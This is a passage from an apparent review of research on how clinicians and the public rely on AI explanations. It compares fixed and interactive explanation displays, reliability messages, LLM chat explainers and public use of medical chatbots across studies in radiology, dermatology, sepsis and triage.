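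Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first used a statistical model that allowed for whether the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. They then kept only the cases in which the LLM was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list of five, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check removes the cases in which the AI's support made most difference, but the result still leaves the benefit of the reasoning itself uncertain.

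They believe that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the LLM's errors, but the results support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong top answer 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five named options look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. Those who read the reasoning followed wrong advice 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the short answer (25% to 31%). Compared with the short answer, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists slightly more likely to accept right advice and no better at rejecting wrong advice.

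### Why dermatology and radiology gave different results

In the skin experiments, a separate classifier made the prediction and the LLM wrote reasons to fit it. In the radiology experiment, the LLM produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so the format could improve the advice. The reasoning may still not be a faithful record of how GPT-4 reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues warn.

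The readers also differed. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years' experience and were judging scans, which is their job. The primary care physicians averaged six years and were identifying skin diseases from a photograph, which most of them did badly. A radiologist who reads that a patient has masses in the liver and a long-blind eye can check both facts in the case description and weigh what they imply. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border has to decide whether it is irregular enough to matter, and may look at the photograph again with that suggestion in mind.

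No experiment here separates these causes. To do so, a study could show the same diagnoses to specialists and lay people, giving some readers in each group explanations from the model that made the diagnosis and others explanations from a second model. Until someone runs that study, a hospital that adds an LLM to an existing risk model should not count on the radiologists' 12.2-point gain, because its LLM would be explaining another model's output, as in the skin experiments.

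### The same explanation, different doctors

Averages can also hide large differences between people with the same job. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, then with the AI's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation included heat maps and compared parts of the image with parts of images the AI had seen in training.

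The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was within chance. The AI alone was out by 9.4 days on average. Individual reactions varied widely:

- One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards.
- Another went from 97% to 69%.
- Two agreed with every estimate in both stages.

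Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether age, experience, earlier opinions of AI or other characteristics predicted who benefited, and found that none did. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (correlation 0.74). This is more encouraging than the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people preferred the less helpful explanations. But the correlation comes from only ten people, so it is a weak basis for relying on self-reports.

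Some of this variation is surely noise. Nobody repeated a stage, so a participant who got worse might have got worse anyway. Everyone saw the explanations last, so some of those who improved may have done so because they had more practice. Estimating gestational age by eye was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the foetus.

A larger study of specialists found a similar spread. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The improvement was small but statistically reliable. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. Some of those declines would occur by chance even if the explanations harmed nobody. A hospital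 that introduces such a display should still check results for individual doctors, since the average gain of 2.8 points is a poor guide to how any one of them will do.

### Explanations that increase acceptance

Several studies show that clinicians like an AI more, or follow it more, when it explains itself. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that an AI that gave explanations in the style of dermatologists made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system than a conventional AI did.

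Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, tested whether clinicians need SHAP values translated. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions before and after seeing advice from a system that predicted how much blood patients would need around an operation. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a short clinical explanation of it. They measured acceptance with the weight of advice:

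weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A doctor who planned for two units of blood, read advice to plan for four and settled on three would score 0.5. The average score was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with the SHAP chart and 0.73 with the chart and clinical text. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose in the same order.

The result is good evidence that clinicians need a SHAP chart translated before they can use it, which fits cardiologists' trouble with the axis labels in the interviews by Haas and colleagues. It does not show that the clinicians made better decisions. The lay people who read LLM text about moles also shifted towards the AI's answers, which made their decisions worse when the AI was wrong.

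### When doctors reject good advice

In many settings, people would do better if they accepted AI advice more often. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and they rejected correct advice mostly when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this problem, especially on difficult scans that did show a bleed.

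Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (October 2026) reported further figures from what appears to be the same trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* had published. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading a scan alone. That would raise the accuracy of a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone to about 88%. Annotations did not reliably save time.

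The 1.84 covers only the scans on which the AI was right. It also compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation. The relevant comparison for explanations is between annotated and plain advice, and in the summary by Gaube and colleagues it favours annotations.

The mix of cases also helps explain why under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 10% of the right advice makes four mistakes, while a doctor who accepts 30% of the wrong advice makes three. With a less reliable AI, over-reliance could do more damage.

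The annotations may have worked because they showed doctors where to look. A radiologist can examine the marked spot and see whether there is blood. The heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues used also marked a place, but did not indicate what was supposed to be there. This difference may be why some explanations help specialists, though neither experiment tested this directly.

### Telling people how reliable the AI is

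A display can tell the reader how far to trust a prediction without giving the reasons for it. Mrs K.'s cardiologist might read, "Of the last 50 alerts for patients in their first week with a new scale, 12 were right." This would give the cardiologist a more direct reason to doubt the alert than a bar chart with weight at the top, but the developer would need to have recorded which patients had a new scale.

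Gurney and colleagues tested messages of this type in a study described in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, and Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) give the full design in *Beyond Predictions*. The 272 participants, recruited online, guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group guessed without AI. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

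To work out the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, on the first model's successes and failures. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the first model's successes from its failures. The researchers deliberately made the test hard. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people each participant judged, and for four of those eight the display wrongly suggested that the AI was reliable.

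Behzad and colleagues write that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions, but Gurney and colleagues report no benefit from stating its overall accuracy. Both report that giving the AI's accuracy on similar cases helped people judge when to follow it, and Behzad and colleagues found this slightly better than giving its confidence. An overall figure of 80% cannot help with that judgement because it is the same for every case.

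Gurney and colleagues apply these results to physicians, but no physicians took part, and income is an easier subject than heart failure. Participants also learned whether they were right after every answer, whereas a cardiologist might find out two weeks later or not at all.

Other experiments outside medicine are less clear. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people a chart of the AI's past performance made them slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, though the change was within chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's predicted probabilities overcame its wrong answers 37.5% of the time and accepted its right answers 75.8% of the time. For those who read LLM explanations, the figures were 16.2% and 84.2%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance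 for wrong answers and missed it by a wide margin for right ones, but both differences run in the same direction as the results for lay people looking at moles.

In the puzzle experiment, every kind of AI support raised accuracy, from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no sign that adding explanations or probabilities to the prediction raised it further. A hospital comparing displays should therefore test the prediction alone as well as a reliability message.

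## Direct comparisons of fixed and interactive explanations

Mrs K.'s cardiologist may wonder whether the new scale caused the alert. A fixed explanation can answer this only if its writer foresaw the question. With an interactive explanation, the cardiologist could check straight away. Supporters expect people who can do this to follow right advice and reject wrong advice more often, but few studies have tested this by comparing interactive explanations with fixed ones. According to the survey *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), fewer than half of the explanation interfaces in published studies were interactive, and many of those only let people click through preset content.

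### How a typed question gets an answer

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues evaluated the Explainability Assistant, a heart-disease assistant. A doctor might type, "What did the model predict for patient 42, and which features contributed most?"

1. The system sends the question to an LLM, together with instructions, part of the earlier conversation and a list of twenty functions. Each entry in the list gives a function's name, when to use it and what details it needs, such as a patient number.
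2. The LLM returns a list of function calls, here `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, and a sentence telling the doctor what it is about to do.
3. The system runs both functions on patient 42's record. The first runs the heart-disease model and the second computes SHAP values.
4. The screen shows the results in templates that the developers wrote in advance, next to the LLM's sentence and the list of functions.

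The LLM does not receive the results, so it cannot invent or distort them. It can still misinterpret the doctor's question and return a correct answer to a different one.

To measure how often this happens, Barbu and colleagues gave six LLMs 343 test messages. They counted a reply as correct if the LLM chose the right functions with the right details, or chose none when none was needed. The best LLM got 90% right and the worst 72%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used in their study with people, got 87%. It did worst when a request conflicted with something the user had said earlier. It handled only 2 of these 15 messages correctly, because it nearly always ran a function when it should have asked what the user meant.

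Some of these mistakes are hard to notice. When a question did not specify a patient, two of the LLMs sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A cardiologist who typed "Why is her risk so high?" could then read an accurate explanation of another patient's alert. The list of functions on the screen would include the wrong patient number, but the cardiologist would have to look at it. The LLM could not catch the error, because it would not see that the record belonged to, say, a man of 45. Some LLMs also answered questions about treatment by running several explanation functions, although a model that predicts a diagnosis provides no information about treatment.

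The approach goes back to TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues described in a 2022 preprint, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It had the same basic parts: one component to interpret the question, one to compute the explanation and a chat window. The main difference was that it used a smaller language model, trained to translate each question into a formal query. Barbu and colleagues put its best accuracy at 76.8%.

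TalkToModel also used a content score to choose the explanation method for the user. It computed several attributions for the same patient, added a little random noise to the inputs that each one ranked highest, and kept the attribution whose top inputs changed the prediction most. Slack and colleagues reported that 73% of healthcare workers said they would use the system over existing tools for understanding a disease model, and that 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. Neither figure measures whether people made better decisions with it.

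A chatbot that cannot run the model cannot check its explanations against it. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* illustrates this with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients to fast-track, first with a simple points rule and later with a chat assistant. With the rule, a clinician can change the result of a blood test for heart damage and see exactly how much it counts. When asked what that change would do, the chat assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons also change from one answer to the next, so the clinician has nothing stable to check them against.

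### A fixed and an explorable display for sepsis

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, accepted by *JMIR Human Factors* in October 2026) comes closest to a direct test with clinicians. Six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals judged patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the help of an AI prediction.

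Each of the 17 participants judged three patients with a fixed display, which listed the most important measurements and explained their clinical meaning in a short text. They judged another three with an explorable display, which let them query the model in several ways. The researchers varied the order. In each set of three, the AI was right about two patients and wrong about one, either raising a false alarm or missing a case.

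| | Fixed display | Explorable display |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions after seeing the AI | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 85.9 | 71.3 |
| Resisted the wrong prediction, everyone | 65% | 47% |
| Resisted it, with intensive-care experience | 86% | 86% |
| Resisted it, with less experience | 50% | 20% |

The two displays led to almost the same accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a large difference. Seventeen people each judged three patients per display, making 51 decisions per display, so the difference of two percentage points is a single decision. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.7 points in favour of the fixed display to 17.6 points in favour of the explorable one. The 76 dermatologists in an earlier experiment gained 2.8 points from fixed explanations, an effect too small for this study to detect in either direction.

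The drawbacks of the explorable display are better established. It was harder to use, took longer and demanded more mental effort, and all three differences were statistically reliable. Clinicians' average confidence also rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the AI's advice on the explorable display, without a matching gain in accuracy.

With both displays, clinicians moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 points, when the explorable display accompanied a false alarm.

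The last two rows of the table are the most worrying and also the least certain. The percentages fit a group of seven experienced and ten less experienced clinicians. Of those ten, five resisted the wrong prediction with the fixed display and two did with the explorable one, a difference of three people. If three people changed in that direction and nobody changed in the other, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance and describe it as an association. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is too weak to show that interactivity makes inexperienced clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions.

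The displays also differed in content. The fixed one included a written clinical interpretation, and the explorable one offered more views of the model. Less experienced clinicians may have needed the written interpretation or been confused by the extra views, and either could explain the result without any effect of interactivity.

### Typing a question or using a dashboard

Other experiments have compared a conversation with a dashboard, with no fixed explanation as a baseline.

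Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or dishonest participation for the payment. The remaining five, mostly students, answered six questions with the Explainability Assistant and six similar ones with a dashboard. Both gave access to the same heart-disease model, SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if tool.

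All five participants could find a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one input with either display. The displays differed most when participants had to name the input that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five gave the right kind of answer, the input with the top SHAP value for that patient. With the dashboard, all five named the input that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the two rankings side by side, and two participants said they couldn't tell which one the question referred to. This is an advantage for the chat, since a doctor who confuses the rankings could explain a patient's risk with inputs that matter across all patients but may matter little for that one.

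The chat caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant said it was Gemini, the LLM that ran the conversation. Someone who believes a chatbot diagnosed the patient has no sound basis for judging how reliable the diagnosis is.

At the median, participants rated the chat two points higher than the fixed display on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. They trusted both displays equally and were equally likely to use either again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave the two identical ratings throughout. All three participants interviewed wanted a combination of the two. Participants made no decisions about patients, so the study provides no evidence on reliance, and five people are too few for the ratings to mean much.

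He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, did study decisions, though not medical ones. They had 306 people recruited online judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Everyone answered alone, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. The AI was right about 70% of the applicants. The researchers divided participants into five groups of about 61:

- The first group saw the prediction without an explanation.
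- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a what-if tool.
- The scripted-chat group requested the same five by clicking buttons in a chat window.
- The steered-chat group had the same chat, with added messages that led them back to the three facts they had named as most important to their first answer.
- The LLM-chat group typed whatever they liked. GPT-4 chose the explanations, read the results and wrote the replies.

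| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | LLM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average session, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The third row contains the main finding. People who saw only the prediction kept more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with 29% for people who used the dashboard and 11% for those who used the LLM chat. All four explanation groups did reliably worse than the prediction-only group on this measure, and the LLM chat group did reliably worse than the dashboard group. Measuring only final accuracy would have missed these differences. Accuracy did not differ reliably across the five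 groups, because people given explanations also took more good advice. No group matched the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

He and colleagues' statistical tests don't support the claim in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ reliably between the displays. Trust rose on only one of three scales, and only compared with no explanation. As a more objective check of understanding, they compared the three facts each person called most important with the SHAP ranking. The LLM-chat group matched the ranking worst, and reliably worse than the groups with the dashboard or either of the other chats.

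The LLM chat result calls for some caution because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment. Its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. GPT-4 is also now an old model. A newer one might choose explanations more sensibly, though it would probably also write more persuasively.

The experiment doesn't show that interactivity caused the over-reliance. Lay people who read fixed LLM text about moles also followed wrong advice more often than people who saw only a prediction. To separate the effect of interactivity from that of the explanation itself, He and colleagues would have needed a sixth group that saw a fixed explanation, such as a printed SHAP chart.

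### Interactive systems with no fixed version to compare

Several teams have built interactive systems for clinicians and tested them without a fixed version for comparison. These studies show how clinicians use such systems, which the controlled comparisons mostly do not cover.

*Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a chat window next to a set of charts. If a typed question resembles one the system can answer by computation, a small language model turns it into a function call, as in TalkToModel. Any other question goes to a general LLM, along with the patient's values and the contents of the current chart. The system therefore doesn't have to reply that it did not understand, but an LLM words some of the answers itself.

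Thirty health professionals, 23 of them nurses, worked through four tasks. Each used the chat about 17 times and the charts about five times. Three in ten questions asked why the model had made its prediction, and nearly a quarter asked for recommendations. All but one participant said the chat helped them understand the explanations. Between the first task and the last, which was about the chat, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.77 to 4.05 out of 5, and trust rose from 3.37 to 3.88.

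Those figures make the system look better than it is. Samimi and colleagues told participants to ask questions and excluded those who asked far fewer than the others or asked unrelated ones, so only willing users of the chat remained. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so ratings may have risen simply because people got used to the system.

The researchers also conclude that scientific evidence "calibrated" trust, but they did not measure whether trust rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, which is needed to show calibration. The design of one chart also makes the conclusion doubtful. The chart compared the typical range of values among patients the model put in the same class, such as blood glucose among those it called diabetic, with the range in medical guidelines. Seventeen participants said the overlap increased their trust. But the researchers had tried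 a wider definition of "typical" and settled on the middle half of patients partly because it agreed well with the medical ranges. The overlap therefore partly reflects that choice and is not a reliable sign that the model had learned sound medicine.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 clinicians. AICare predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and preterm birth for women expecting more than one baby. It plots a patient's risk as a curve over past visits. Clinicians can click any input to overlay its history on the curve, and can read an LLM's summary. Each participant judged five patients with AICare and five with a plain digital record.

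With AICare, workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a scale of 100 and confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, both statistically significant changes. The researchers could analyse accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (25 to 29 correct decisions out of 40), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians did better with AICare and the three junior ones did worse, though the juniors' drop was only from 11 correct decisions to 9.

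The plain record contained no prediction. Any benefit could have come from the risk estimate, from seeing blood results as a curve instead of a table, or from the interactive features, and the results do not show which. The rise in confidence is not clearly a benefit, because nobody knows whether it was justified.

Screen recordings of 12 participants are more informative. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. Seniors also moved between the history and the current values about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the AI's logic and the juniors as using its summary to organise their own thinking. This reading is tentative because there were only three juniors, but it fits the sepsis study, in which experience protected people from the wrong prediction.

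In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American clinicians to think aloud while working through two difficult hospital cases with an LLM. The LLM was giving advice, not explaining another model's prediction. The clinicians used it to look up facts such as a drug dose in 86% of the encounters, and in 70% they skimmed the reply for the part they wanted. "I'm not actually reading all of this," said one hospital doctor, who only wanted to know whether the plan was acceptable. The clinicians asked at least one follow-up question in about 40% of encounters.

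Some of the clinicians also reviewed 14 designs for showing an AI's reasoning. They liked tables, cards and diagrams that displayed all the relevant factors at once, and disliked having to zoom, open layers or move sliders. They found probabilities unhelpful, and one said that a confidence of 63% did not correspond to any decision they make. Spoken answers seemed impractical because a listener cannot skim them or jump back to a lab result. Rahdari and colleagues did not measure whether any format led to better decisions, so these findings are evidence only of which formats clinicians will accept.

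### What a reader gains by asking

The theoretical case for interaction is that different readers need different information. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) compares explanation to teaching physics, where a good teacher says different things to students who know calculus and students who don't. With an interactive explanation, people can ask for what they are missing, for example by restricting the explanation to women over 50. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, add that people can use an interactive system for purposes its designers did not have in mind, such as checking whether a prediction treated someone fairly.

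In the interviews reported in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 22 of 26 practitioners called it important to be able to ask custom questions, and 24 wanted reliable measures of whether an explanation was accurate. Conversational explanations let users ask questions but don't necessarily provide such measures.

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) provides the best evidence that asking questions improves understanding. Participants saw fixed explanations of three neural networks that made the same predictions for different reasons, and had to say which would be most accurate on new data. Choosing well required understanding the explanations. After a free conversation with a human expert, who answered in place of an AI system, participants chose better and also rated their comprehension, acceptance and trust higher. Merely liking an explanation is much less likely to improve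 results on this test than on a questionnaire. The result suggests that developers, whose job includes picking models, could benefit from a conversational system as good as a human expert. It doesn't show whether a cardiologist would benefit from talking to an LLM.

Interaction also lets a reader check a claim. Mrs K.'s cardiologist could remove the weight reading, see that there would be no alert without it, and ask her about the scale. In the AICare study, one chief physician noticed that the LLM's summary flagged a digestive disease although the record showed none, an error that a reader with only the summary could not have caught.

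Checking in this way requires an initial doubt. A cardiologist who doesn't suspect the scale will ask why the risk is high and get weight, heart rate and steps, the same list the fixed text already gives. This may be why experience matters so much in these studies. Experienced clinicians notice what looks odd and ask about it, while inexperienced ones have the same tools but fewer suspicions, so every answer may make the prediction look better supported to them.

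Another chief physician lost trust in AICare because it gave weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, where medical convention would not. The model might have been wrong, or it might have found something useful. Clinicians who judge a prediction by whether its reasons look familiar will reject some correct predictions along with the wrong ones, and the study did not record how often that happened.

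Once developers know which question readers keep asking, they can often answer it in a fixed display. Adding the line "Without the weight readings the estimate would be 59%, below the alert threshold" to the cardiologist's text would give everybody the answer from the what-if tool, including people who would never have opened it. Logs of typed questions could therefore be valuable even to a hospital that ends up without a chatbot.

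### Effort, false understanding and fluent text

Interaction takes time that clinicians may not have. In the loan experiment, sessions with the LLM chat lasted 40 minutes longer than sessions with a bare prediction, or about four minutes more per loan. Some of that time was probably spent waiting, since each decision took an average of 13 calls to the LLM, and participants had to view at least two explanations before moving on. Even so, a cardiologist with two minutes between appointments could not work that way. AICare lowered workload compared with reading raw records, but when Fredriksdotter and colleagues compared the explorable display with a good fixed summary, the fixed summary was less work.

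Rahdari and colleagues observed that people who are short of time stop asking questions. An interactive explanation then works like a fixed one, so users may not get the benefits that designers expect from dialogue.

A second worry is that exploring a system makes people feel they understand it when they don't, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. He and colleagues think this illusion explains why people with explanations gave up so many right answers. In their data, people who thought they understood the AI better, found the explanations more useful or trusted the AI more also over-relied on it more. This supports their view only indirectly, because trust could cause both the feeling of understanding and the over-reliance. A direct test would compare how well people predict what the AI will do with new cases to how well they think they understand it.

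The third objection concerns the way LLMs write. The scripted chat and the LLM chat offered the same five explanations, and people kept 23% of their right answers with the first and 11% with the second, though this difference was not statistically significant. In the LLM chat, people could type freely and GPT-4 presented the results in fluent prose. He and colleagues suspect that the prose made the explanations more convincing without making them more informative. The weaker match with the SHAP ranking supports this, since people seem to have had a less accurate idea of what influenced the model.

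The Explainability Assistant avoids this problem by using templates, so the LLM does not describe the results. However, one participant complained that the assistant returned ranked tables when asked for the single most important factor. Designers face a tradeoff, because the prose that makes a conversational system pleasant to use is also the part most likely to persuade people of something false.

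### A simple first screen

The most popular remedy is a short default explanation with more detail on request. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend it for teams with mixed experience, and their participants suggested something similar without being asked. Zhu and colleagues want the first screen to show the overall risk trend and the top three drivers. The ventilator screen's designers took a similar view. None of these groups has compared such a design with a fixed or fully explorable one, so the recommendation is a reasonable guess.

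Rahdari and colleagues' interviews count partly against it. Clinicians complained that they lost the big picture when they had to open things, and that layers made it slower to compare options. Typing a question bothered them less because it left everything else on the screen. Similarly, Samimi and colleagues' first prototype was mainly a chat in which charts appeared on request, but after feedback from two nurses they rebuilt it with the charts always in view and the chat at the side.

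These findings can be reconciled. Choosing between four antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys means comparing several options on several criteria, and hiding any of them makes the comparison harder. Mrs K.'s alert has one number and three main reasons, which fit on one screen. A sensible rule would be to show everything needed for the decision together and reserve extra views for questions about the model.

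A layered design might also protect inexperienced clinicians. If they rarely open the extra views, they will mostly use the fixed summary, and more of them resisted the wrong prediction with that display.

### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers have tested this mostly with fixed explanations and outside medicine. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a large 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered first performed better together with the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos included the same procedure in a 2021 experiment on ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice, and He and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that such methods reduce over-reliance. Overall, the evidence on whether answering first helps is mixed, and in the dermatology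 experiments the order made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Having people answer alone first has not been enough to stop them from deferring to wrong AI advice when explanations are interactive. Everyone in the loan experiment did this, yet people in the LLM-chat group still gave up about nine in ten of their right answers when the AI disagreed. They might have done even worse without a first answer, but He and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's advice straight away, so we can't tell.

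The steered chat was meant to make more use of the first answer. It reminded people of their own reasons and showed how the AI had treated those reasons, so that they would weigh the two against each other. People kept 26% of their right answers with the steering and 23% without it, which is not a reliable difference.

A more natural form of commitment seemed to help in the interviews by Rahdari and colleagues. Five of the 12 clinicians first had to write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and stating their question, and give it to the LLM. These clinicians checked whether the LLM had identified the main problem and criticised its advice in detail. One objected that an item the LLM had listed as a step wasn't one, and that the LLM should have said to put the patient on oxygen. The other seven, who had typed whatever they liked, mostly looked things up. But the two groups consisted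 of different people, and the note changed several things at once. The clinicians had thought the case through, the LLM received better information, and it was playing the part of a specialist. Writing a note also takes time that few doctors will spend on a routine alert.

As a further safeguard, Barbu and colleagues propose a display that separates the chatbot from the model that makes the prediction, so that people know which of the two to doubt. They have not yet built or tested it.

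### The comparison that is still missing

Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, planned an experiment to compare fixed charts with conversation when people judge whether someone is lying. They expected conversation to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but their short paper reports no results. The loan experiment gives some reason to expect that conversation would make people less likely to reject wrong advice.

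A medical version would not have to be very large. Suppose the sepsis study was right that 50% of less experienced clinicians resist a wrong prediction with a fixed display and 20% with an explorable one. If each clinician saw one wrong prediction, a study would need about 40 such clinicians per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each clinician several wrong predictions would reduce that number. Both displays would have to contain the same information, so that they differed only in whether clinicians could explore it, and a third group should see the prediction alone. A fourth group could start with the fixed display and open the rest on request, which would finally test the design that many of these researchers recommend.

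## Experiments in which the public talks to a medical chatbot

Patients can already ask an AI about their health, regardless of which systems their hospital uses. A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Among these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

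Mrs K. could do the same on Tuesday morning by asking a general chatbot whether she can wait until Thursday to call the nurse. The chatbot has no access to the model behind her alert, so it can only offer medical information, which she has to use to decide for herself. Most of the experiments below test this kind of conversation, in which the LLM gives advice and does not explain another model's prediction. They are good evidence on whether AI text needs testing with its intended readers, but only indirect evidence on interactive explanations.

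### Ten invented illnesses

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were ill and decide what to do. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five responses was best: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance.
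2. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers merged these lists into an answer key.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.
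4. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition from the answer key counted as correct.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
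| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who looked things up for themselves. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group named one in at most about 48% of cases. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing how to respond to the illness. Overall, participants chose the best response 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was.

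GPT-4o users were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical questions. As in the food experiment, people gave higher ratings to the option that served them worse.

### Where the information was lost

Participants often told the model only part of their scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and in nine of those 16 the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant whose scenario described symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

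Small omissions could greatly change GPT-4o's advice. In a scenario about a bleed on the brain, two people told it about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other did not, and GPT-4o suggested lying down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

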